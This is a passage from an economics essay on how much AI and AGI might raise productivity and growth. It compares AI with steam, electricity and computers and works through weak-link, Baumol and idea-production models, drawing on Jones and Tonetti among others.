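Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the article that made factory electrification famous among economists. He argued that computers were following the same course as the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, and had not yet reached the stage at which productivity rises. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) estimated that by the late 1980s computers had spread about as far as electric power had in factories at the start of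 the 20th century. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. Many firms also used the new machines in old ways, connecting personal computers to the company mainframe as display terminals, much as mill owners had used motors to turn the old shafts.

Crafts argued instead that computers were already making a normal contribution for a technology of their kind, and that the puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon. He estimated that information and communications technology added 0.69 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to 1990. Steam never added that much in Britain, and electricity added 0.56 points a year in the United States between 1899 and 1929. If he is right, the weak productivity growth of the computer years had other causes.

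The acceleration David had hoped for came in the second half of the 1990s. Labour productivity in American business outside farming grew by 1.54% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001. In the accounts Crafts cites, the contribution of information technology rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to explain the whole increase. But the boom lasted only about a decade, and economists usually date its end to around 2004. According to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since. The surge of the 1920s lasted much longer. David and Wright regard it as the start of a high-growth era that continued into the 1970s.

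Computers also remain a small part of the economy. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk to the San Francisco Fed, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2025) said that the share of American GDP paid to computers rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2%. People use vastly more computing power than they did, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown. Jones attributes this to the tasks that computers could not speed up. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's 2026 essay on AI, notes in Conversable Economist (2026) that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. He asks whether anyone who had known this in 1970 would have predicted that the American economy would go on growing at 2% a year.

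### Two readings of the 2% trend

Jones has spent much of his career studying a chart of the steady growth that Davidson noted. It shows American income per person growing by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time, but none of them moved growth away from that rate for long.

Jones (2025) suggests that growth would have slowed without big inventions, though the chart is often taken to mean that they do not raise growth. Each technology eventually runs out of easy gains, and new ideas become harder to find, so an economy needs a steady supply of big inventions just to keep growing at the same rate. Jones calls this the Red Queen theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. On this view, AI may simply be the next invention that keeps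 growth at 2%.

Crafts's estimates allow a rough check. The last column below follows from his figures for the share of growth that each technology supplied.

| Technology | Period | Contribution, in points a year | Growth of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 1.1% |
| Electricity in the US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 2.0% |
| Electricity in the US | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 2.1% |
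| Information technology in the US | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 2.3% |
| Information technology in the US | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 1.4% |
| Information technology in the US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 3.3% |

In the 1920s electricity accounted for nearly half of all growth in income per person, yet growth was barely above its usual rate. Without electricity, and with nothing in its place, growth would have been about 1.1%. Crafts warns against taking his estimates this literally, because people would have invested some of the money that went into electricity in other things. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that electricity did nothing for growth.

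*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also favours the Red Queen view. It estimates what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates. In their model, 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 disappears. This covers automation of every kind, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single invention, but it suggests that 2% growth required continual change.

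If big inventions never affect growth, AGI should not affect it either. On the Red Queen reading, they do add to growth, but growth has stayed at 2% because the gains from new inventions have offset the fading of old ones. An invention that added much more, or made other inventions come faster, would then push growth above 2%, so the past rate sets no upper limit on future growth. Jones calls continued 2% growth the "worst case scenario" for AI. He expects profound changes over the next 25 years, though not necessarily over the next five.

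The way people live can also change greatly while the growth rate stays constant. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* that electrification explains about half of the increase in factory and other machine operatives in the United States between 1910 and 1940, and 18% of the decline in farmers.

### How much the cases show about timing

People may have chosen these examples because they were slow, which is a reason for caution. This is partly true of electricity. David was trying to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, so he had reason to look for an earlier technology that had also taken a long time. Steam and computers would be on almost anyone's list of the most important technologies, regardless of their speed. But three cases are a small sample, and the group they come from is vaguely defined. David and Wright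 cite a list that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and they worry that history may be too short to contain so many revolutions.

Railways can be counted as part of steam or as a separate technology, and the choice changes how long their economic effects seem to have taken. Britain's first major line opened in 1830. By the early 1850s the country had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 it had invested the equivalent of 30% of a year's GDP in railways. They added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth in their first two decades and 0.26 in the next two. Crafts counts them as part of steam, and they help explain why its contribution to productivity growth peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt. Counted separately, railways took 20 to 40 years to reach the same peak.

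Steam's peak came within about 30 years if the count starts with the Lancashire boiler instead of Watt's patent. As with solar power, most of the earlier delay was the time engineers needed to make the technology cheap enough, so Watt's engine is a poor guide to what happens once affordable AGI exists.

Electricity is a better guide. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower were on sale from 1885, but the surge in productivity began around 1919. Firms spent much of that time wearing out old plants and learning how to design new ones, and firms adopting AGI may face similar work. They were also waiting for power from large central stations, which became much cheaper only after about 1914. AI, by contrast, reaches firms over networks that already exist. Computers took less time, with the productivity boom beginning about 25 years after the microprocessor appeared in 1971.

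The economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison of computers with electricity, arguing that computing had become cheaper much faster. David replied that the real price of electric power fell by 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948, almost as fast as the 7.9% a year for computer services from 1987 to 1993. But he thought it odd to compare such different spans of time. From 1892 to 1902, nearer the start of electrification, the price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year. That figure supports Triplett, because if falling prices speed up adoption, a technology whose price falls faster than electricity's did should also spread faster.

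Crafts applied this history to AI in *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, telling the University of Sussex that the three examples "illustrate that time-lags are to be expected". The evidence supports that modest conclusion, since the effect on productivity peaked roughly 10 to 40 years after the machines were good enough for wide use. Some forecasts go further, such as AI researcher Nathan Lambert's (2026) *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, which describes the industry as being in the first five years of a 50-year process. The historical cases are compatible with 50 years but give no reason to prefer it to 20, and the delays have become shorter with each technology.

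### Why they show little about eventual size

Jones's chart begins in 1870, so it leaves out the one time when growth in a leading economy clearly rose to a higher level and stayed there. Crafts's figures imply that British income per person grew by about 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.5% from 1800 to 1830 and 1.1% from 1830 to 1860. Total output, which also reflects a growing population, grew by 0.6% a year in the 1760s and 1770s and 2.4% between 1831 and 1873. The long-run growth rate can therefore increase several-fold, though in Britain this took most of a century.

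Crafts thought it "surely misconceived" to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam, because steam's contribution was never large enough. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run. This helps to reconcile the British acceleration with the flat American trend, because a single invention may raise growth only temporarily, while a better way of producing inventions can raise it permanently. The IMF's article describes AI as likely to be such a method. If so, the Industrial Revolution is a closer precedent for AI than the electric motor is, and it gives much less support to the expectation of small effects.

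Some economies have also grown far faster than 2% for long periods. China's output grew by almost 10% a year on average for three decades after its market reforms began in 1978, and Japan's grew nearly as fast from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. People in those countries built factories, moved to cities and learned new trades fast enough to sustain such growth, so there is no general human or physical limit close to 2%. But both countries were catching up with richer ones, whose methods they could copy, and they could also move millions of workers off farms and invest a large part of their income.

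An economy that has AGI but hardly uses it would be in a position partly like that of the catch-up economies, because the technology would exist and firms would only have to adopt it. But it would have no working example to copy. A Chinese manufacturer in 1990 could visit a foreign factory that already worked well, whereas the first firms to reorganise around AGI will have to find out for themselves what works. The catch-up economies prove that growth near 10% is possible but not that it is likely, since many poor countries had the same foreign methods to copy and grew slowly anyway.

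AGI differs most from the earlier technologies in what it could replace. Steam engines and motors replaced muscle, and computers replaced some routine mental work, but people still had to do most of the remaining tasks. None of these technologies could do research by itself, although Jones notes that better instruments and computers automated parts of it without raising growth above 2%. Garfinkel, in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, but argues that AI could belong to a rarer class of revolutionary technologies if it eventually replaces human workers.

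Growth accounting shows roughly how much this could matter. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per British worker grew by 5.2% a year, but this added just 0.06 percentage points a year to growth because steam engines accounted for only about 1.2% of national income. Labour's share was far larger, and Crafts gives it a weight of 60% in his accounts of the British economy. If AGI could do any job that people do, and increased the effective workforce by 5.2% a year, the same method would give 0.6 × 5.2, or about 3.1 points a year, roughly 50 times the contribution from steam.

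This calculation assumes that labour would keep its 60% share while AI made more and more of it available. Computing's share shrank as computing became cheaper. If the work AI does became just as cheap while some other necessary work stayed scarce, the share that mattered for growth would shrink too.

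## How tasks left to people limit the gains

A share shrinks like this when people cannot do much with more of one thing unless they also get more of another. Suppose a company sells fitted kitchens and employs ten people on equal pay. Three design the kitchens, two order parts and do the paperwork, and five install the kitchens. Together they finish ten kitchens a week. If AI takes over the design, ordering and paperwork and does it all almost instantly, the company still finishes ten kitchens a week, because five installers cannot fit any more. It could dismiss the five office workers and save their wages, or retrain them as installers and finish 20. Either way, cutting the AI's design time from a minute to a second per kitchen would then gain the company almost nothing.

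Installation is a weak link, an essential task whose scarcity limits total output no matter how cheap the other tasks become. Most products depend on longer chains of tasks. For the iPhone, Jones lists design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer management, and says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects.

### When one failure spoils the product

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a model of such chains, called the O-ring model. According to Conversable Economist, it is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which turned brittle in the cold and leaked, destroying the shuttle in 1986. The model multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together. If each of five steps goes right 90% of the time, the product comes out right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If machines make four of the steps perfect, the figure rises to 90% and stays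 there until somebody improves the fifth.

That fifth step is now worth more, because improving it from 90% to 95% adds five percentage points, compared with three before automation. The labour economist David Autor wrote in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps gain in value. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the model to single jobs, where getting a task mostly right doesn't mean that most of the job is done, as with a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

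In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to Kremer's model. A worker has a fixed number of hours, so when a machine takes one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, so the product comes out right 59% of the time. A machine then takes over one step and gets it right only 85% of the time, but the freed time lets the worker raise the other four to 93%. The product now comes out right 64% of the time, though a firm that compared the machine with the worker on that step alone would have rejected the machine.

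They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together before automating any of them is profitable, so adoption can come in jumps even while the machines improve smoothly. Workers who keep the bottleneck tasks can earn more, so indices of how "exposed" a job is to AI overstate how many people it will displace. Jones gives the example of radiologists. Because they do more than read scans, there are more of them today, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since AI can take over the whole job.

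### What infinite productivity would add

Growth economists usually model scarce quantities rather than failures. Divide the economy's tasks into those that machines take over, which produce an amount *M*, and those left to people, which produce *H*. In the standard model, total output *Y* is given by

*Y*^(−ρ) = *aM*^(−ρ) + *bH*^(−ρ), where ρ = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights *a* and *b* reflect how important each group of tasks is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one group makes up for less of the other. At σ = 0, the two must come in fixed proportions, like design and installation at the kitchen company. Below 1, both are essential, so there is a limit to how much output can rise by increasing *M* alone. At 1 or above, enough *M* can raise output without limit.

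When σ = 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula is the same as the one for average speed over a journey split into two equal distances. A driver who covers both halves at 50 km/h averages 50. Covering the second half at 500 km/h raises the average to 91, and covering it instantly would raise it to 100, the maximum possible while the first half is still driven at 50.

Jones and Tonetti use this model to ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. Let *s* be the share of all spending that goes to those tasks today. The answer takes three steps:

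1. In a competitive market, each group's share of spending equals its share of the right-hand side. The human tasks therefore have *bH*^(−ρ) = (1 − *s*)*Y*^(−ρ).
2. As *M* grows without limit, *M*^(−ρ) shrinks to zero and only the human term remains. The new output, *Y*′, satisfies *Y*′^(−ρ) = *bH*^(−ρ) = (1 − *s*)*Y*^(−ρ).
3. Solving for the gain gives *Y*′/*Y* = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of spending | Output multiplies by, at σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
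|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so at σ = 0.5 an unlimited free supply of it would make the country about 2% richer. Labour receives around two-thirds of GDP, and for the second row Jones and Tonetti make the rougher assumption that half of that pays for work a person could do remotely at a computer. Automating all of this work is close to having AGI without robots, and at σ = 0.3, their preferred value, it would raise output by only 19%.

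Whether 19% is small depends on how quickly it comes. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 points a year to growth, nearly doubling the usual rate. Jones and Tonetti noted in their January 2026 version that the 50% gain at σ = 0.5 would add several points a year if it came within a decade. The extra growth would then end. The formula limits how much richer a given round of automation can make people, but it doesn't limit growth until that gain is complete.

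The table's results depend heavily on σ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of those studies gives 0.3, and two newer studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these estimates as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms in the data could also automate new tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace than it is when the set of automated tasks stays fixed.

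### When displaced workers take up the remaining tasks

The formula also holds *H* fixed in its second step, so people whose work is automated contribute nothing afterwards. If the kitchen company's designers became installers instead of leaving, the company could double its output.

The same correction applies to the whole economy. If all the labour and capital that automation frees could move to the remaining tasks, and were as productive there as the labour and capital already in use, *H* would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Output would rise by the same factor on top of the original gain, which changes the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ).

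| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everybody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.009 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Half of all labour | 1.19 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Nearly everything | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

The 19% gain for AGI without robots becomes nearly 80% if office workers can become nurses, electricians and roofers of ordinary skill. Few could do so within a year, and many never would, so the gain in any real decade would fall between the columns. The fuller model behind Jones and Tonetti's simulations lets workers move freely, and its formula for how automation raises labour productivity contains the larger exponent. The small numbers that commentators often quote from the paper come from the simpler exercise.

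### Why spending moves to the slow tasks

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how prices change when some work speeds up and other work does not, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. As a society gets richer, a concert therefore becomes more expensive relative to a shirt or a lamp, which factories make with ever less labour.

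When productivity grows faster in some tasks than in others, spending shifts toward the slow tasks if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. An example is a two-part economy with σ = 0.5, where each part initially receives half of all spending and machines improve only at their half.

| Output of the machines' tasks | Total output | Share of spending on the machines' tasks | Gain in total output from the next doubling |
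|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.5% |

The first doubling of machine output raises total output by a third, but once machines produce 100 times as much, another doubling adds very little, because by then people spend almost all their money on what machines cannot do. For the same reason, total output would be nearly the same whether AI became infinitely productive or only 100 times better than a person.

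This explains how computing power could increase so much without raising economic growth. It also suggests that an economy escapes the slowdown by giving machines more tasks, since making them better at the tasks they already do soon brings little further gain.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti's historical accounts support that suggestion. They split TFP growth into two parts:

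TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline includes people getting better at a given task, plus every other source of growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the equation is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. On these estimates, nearly all of the growth came from machines improving at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. Elsewhere the gap ranged from at least 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in the computer industry. People's slow progress is less surprising given that official statistics already remove the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates are than those of 1950 at inverting matrices without a computer.

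In this accounting, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Stopping new automation in 1950 therefore removes 87% of later TFP growth in the model. Machines would have kept improving at their old tasks but become a trivial part of the economy, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%.

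All of this requires knowing how many tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more tasks that people could in principle perform, such as fitting windscreens in a car factory, and estimated how automated each one was at each date. According to these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

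The authors call this measurement "heroic", and in the January version they called it the key weak link in their results. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding nearly disappears. Both figures are minimum estimates, so the true gap could still be larger. The choice of σ has a smaller but still considerable effect. At σ = 0.1, the growth lost without new automation is 57% of the total. At σ = 0.5 it is 134%, meaning that TFP would have fallen.

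### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research. Research may also have its own weak links. They run the model with two sets of numbers, and the results here come from the March 2026 version.

The first set continues the trends of American private business. Growth per person rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is only 13% higher than with steady 2% growth. In the second set, every machine in the economy improves as fast as the computer industry's machines have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

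Both simulations begin in 2020, so their dates are better read as delays than as calendar years. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2% a year, which the United States has not sustained since then, so the economy has already fallen behind it. In that simulation, growth would near 10% about 20 years after machines everywhere began to improve like computers, and would explode within 40 years.

Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which the paper measures with a number called Φ. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth brings on a bigger one, and if it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. A rough version is

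Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

For private business this gives (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 1, and for computers (0.5% + 4%/0.7)/3%, or about 2. The precise figure for private business is 0.95, just below the threshold. Because this is so close to the threshold, the "business as usual" economy eventually grows by 19% a year but takes a very long time to approach that rate.

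For each set of numbers, Jones and Tonetti also vary the long-run outcome. In one case, machines eventually do everything. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth ultimately falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their work. Tasks that might stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If past business trends continue, these cases look the same for 75 years, so no one could tell from economic data from the 2020s which case applies.

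The results have changed as the authors revised the paper.

| Version | σ | Income above trend in 2040 and 2060, on past business trends | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 4% and 19% | not simulated |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 3% and 13% | 9.6% |
| Jones's slides, May 2026 | not stated | 4% and 15% | 13% |

The slow forecast has been fairly stable, but the range of scenarios has widened. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, Balsinde reports that AI may deliver explosive growth "with a 75-year delay". A month later, Jones and Tonetti's paper also included a scenario in which explosive growth begins before 2060. They regard their two sets of numbers as extremes and expect a mixture of both.

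### Estimates for a single decade

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the much-cited estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would take on by the saving on that work. By his estimates, about 20% of work was exposed to AI, firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within the decade, and automation would cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a gain of roughly 0.65% over the decade, or 0.06 to 0.07 points a year.

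Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year that some of these inputs were too low, and put the gain at 0.7 points a year. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* later applied a similar method to conversations with its model Claude and arrived at 1.8 points a year, taking Claude's own estimates of the time it saved as given. The figure dropped to between 1.0 and 1.2 when the company allowed for tasks at which Claude failed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, and allowing for bottlenecks lowered it further. *AI Economics* (2026) puts Anthropic's estimate at about 16 times Acemoglu's and attributes the gap to different views of what AI does when people use it. In addition, Anthropic's figure is for labour productivity, which usually grows faster than TFP, the measure Acemoglu used.

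Acemoglu's inputs described the AI of 2023 and are now out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots that helped people write or answer customers. Neither covered AI agents. The Decoder reports that by January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude could succeed at half of the tasks that take around 19 hours if a user could correct it along the way. If AI can do that much, there is little reason to expect that firms will find it worth using for only under 5% of work by 2034. Anthropic's own estimate also left out any future improvement in the models.

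Acemoglu's method has held up better than his estimates. Multiplying the affected tasks' share of costs by the saving approximates the gain well for a small change, whatever the value of σ, but not for AGI, because AGI would change the cost shares.

### Whether the weak links stay weak

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. The model describes past automation well, but some of the numbers it treats as fixed, possibly including σ, may change with AI.

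A firm can sometimes redesign its product so that it no longer needs the slow task. The kitchen company might sell units that customers click together themselves, and so need no installers. Jones and Tonetti handle such changes by keeping the list of tasks fixed and letting people invent new procedures for each one. Farmers, for example, once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the click-together kitchen is a huge improvement in the productivity of installation, but no one could tell from past data when such an improvement was coming.

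The history of computing gives some idea of how much redesign can achieve. Suppose computing has become 99% cheaper since 2000, relative to everything else. If σ were 0.3 and people had found no new uses for computing, its share of spending would have fallen to 0.01^0.7, or about 4%, of its earlier level. In fact, computers' share of American business income fell only from about 4.3% to 3.0%. People evidently kept finding new uses for cheap computers, so over a few decades the economy adjusts far better than σ = 0.3 alone would imply. But the share did fall, which it would not have done if computing could easily replace everything else.

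AI may also reach the weak links in jumps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI is more useful for a step if it can also do the steps on either side, because then nobody has to hand the work back and forth. They find that people do tend to give AI adjacent steps, and that they use it less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. In their model, improvements in AI bring little gain until it can handle a long run of steps, and then a large gain at once. Estimates of σ based on gradual changes before that point could be a poor guide to what comes after it.

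Coey's next objection is that inventors will focus on the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same formula, but real inventors work on what pays most. Baumol's disease strengthens this incentive, because once 90% of spending goes to the slow tasks, halving their cost is worth far more than any further progress elsewhere. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find something similar in a model where machines learn from data. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows toward the tasks with the least data, and machines eventually do everything as long as more data keeps making them better. Even then, the last human tasks disappear ever more slowly.

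The incentive has long existed without having that effect everywhere. Rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on health care and education for decades, so anyone who could make a nurse or a teacher twice as productive would have earned a fortune. A large reward speeds up the search for such improvements only if the people searching have some way to find them. The case for expecting more from AGI is that it might give them a way to do so.

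Coey also proposes treating AI as a stock of digital workers that firms can expand by investing in it. Human labour holds back growth in the model because its supply is limited, and digital workers would not have that limit. However, capital in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely in any task that it does well enough. Digital workers would change the result only if they were good at the tasks that machines do worst. Software alone cannot rewire a building, so a billion digital workers without bodies would still leave the economy at the ceiling for office work. Coey's better argument about such tasks is that people and machines can do them together, whereas the model assigns each task to one or the other. An electrician with an AI adviser might work faster than either alone, which would raise output at the weak link without removing the person.

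In July 2026 the blogger Bayesian Investor went further, claiming that machines will soon do the physical tasks too. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast case. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy rather than people. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether general-purpose AI has changed the rate of automation.

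Bayesian Investor, who read a later version of the paper with σ at 0.2, blames the slow forecasts almost entirely on that low value, but the automation rate has a larger effect in the model's equations. As long as investment keeps capital's share of income steady, automation's contribution to growth equals the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). At the historical rate of 1.7%, cutting σ from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers that contribution from 3.4 points a year to 2.1. Raising the rate to the computer industry's 4% more than doubles it at any σ. For growth of 30%, machines would have to take over between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times as fast as ChatGPT's estimate for the past 70 years. That is conceivable if one kind of robot can learn nursing, wiring and roofing at about the same time, but very unlikely if engineers have to solve each one separately.

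## Whether automated research escapes the limits

Research is the most likely way for AGI to lift growth above 2% permanently. A robot can fit only one kitchen at a time, but every installer can use a better method once somebody invents it. New ideas can thus raise productivity everywhere, and the extra income pays for more research, which is the feedback loop in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Since people do most research today, millions of AI researchers might greatly speed up this loop, unless research has weak links of its own.

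### Why ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an idea production function. A common version is

yearly increase in *Z* = ζ × *R* × *Z*^φ

Here *Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as productivity or the number of transistors on a chip. *R* is the amount of research, and ζ is a constant that converts research into progress. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is positive, they help, as when better computers speed up the design of the next computers. If it is negative, they get in the way, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Dividing by *Z* gives the growth rate:

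growth rate of *Z* = ζ × *R* × *Z*^(φ − 1)

If φ were 1, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth constant forever. If φ is below 1, growth slows unless *R* keeps rising.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research had fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s. EIG, an American think tank, raises this as a problem for AI forecasts in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Economic models predict that more researchers bring more growth, but growth in the leading economies did not rise as the world added many more researchers.

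A one-off increase in research therefore raises growth only temporarily. Suppose φ is −2, close to what Bloom and his colleagues estimated for the whole economy, and productivity is growing by 2% a year when AI multiplies research effort by ten. Growth jumps to 20%. If research effort then stays at its new level, growth falls to 2.5% after 12 years, when productivity has doubled, and returns to 2% after 15. By then productivity is 2.15 times its starting level, compared with 1.35 times if growth had stayed at 2%. Keeping growth at 20% would require research effort to grow by about 60% a year.

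### Weak links inside research

The formula treats research as a single activity. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, splits it into tasks. (He and Charles Jones are different economists.) He replaces *R* with an average of the tasks' outputs. The type of average depends on a number, θ, which is lower when a slow task holds up the rest more. At θ = −1 it is the same kind of average as the driver's speed over two equal distances, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. An earlier study that he co-wrote estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was below zero in nearly all of them and about −1 in the median field.

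Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If AI makes machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and also takes over some of the researchers' tasks, the rate of progress on a fixed budget rises by a factor of (1/(⅔ × ρ))², where ρ is the fraction of their tasks that researchers keep.

| Where AI is infinitely productive | Progress multiplies by |
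|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 |
| All the tasks that machines already do | 2.25 |
| Those, plus 25% of researchers' tasks | 4 |
| Those, plus 50% | 9 |
| Those, plus 90% | 225 |

As in the wider economy, how many tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. Benjamin Jones applies this to Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. If people still had to do more than about half of their present research tasks, AI could not speed up progress tenfold, however capable it was. Once AI had taken over 80% of the tasks, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough to reach that speed.

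He gives an example from his own field, economics. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times faster than they used to. Telescopes and microscopes have also improved on human eyesight almost without limit. These examples support a low θ more directly than his estimates do, because the estimates come from differences between people on research teams, not from changes in machines.

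The limits also apply at two levels, because slow tasks hold back research and slow-moving fields hold back total output. Research would have to speed up in most fields before growth could multiply. But a much smaller acceleration would still matter. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15 over 150 years, while 2.6% multiplies them by almost 50.

Benjamin Jones has since applied this approach to real use of AI in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions on which he was a lead author. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, its model estimates that if every scientist used current AI wherever it helps, output would roughly double in computer science and statistics and rise by 41% in chemistry. If AI did everything except physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in the computational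 fields but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. In this model, AGI without robots would therefore leave biology and chemistry far short of a tenfold speed-up, though the model ignores much of the cost of equipment and materials.

### Proofs and proteins

In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Moll and Imas have doubts about double-digit growth, but they link to this result as evidence that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening.

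The proof probably won't raise output soon. Real water never reaches infinite speed, and aircraft engineers already use approximate solutions checked in wind tunnels. Mathematics can become valuable much later. In 1917 Johann Radon worked out how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines through it, the mathematics behind the medical CT scanner. The first hospital scanner came in 1971, after engineers had computers and suitable X-ray detectors. By then, one of the CT scanner's inventors had worked out the mathematics again, unaware of Radon's paper. A faster algorithm could become valuable within days, because programmers can put it straight into software. The skill that produced the proofs may therefore be worth more to the economy than the theorems.

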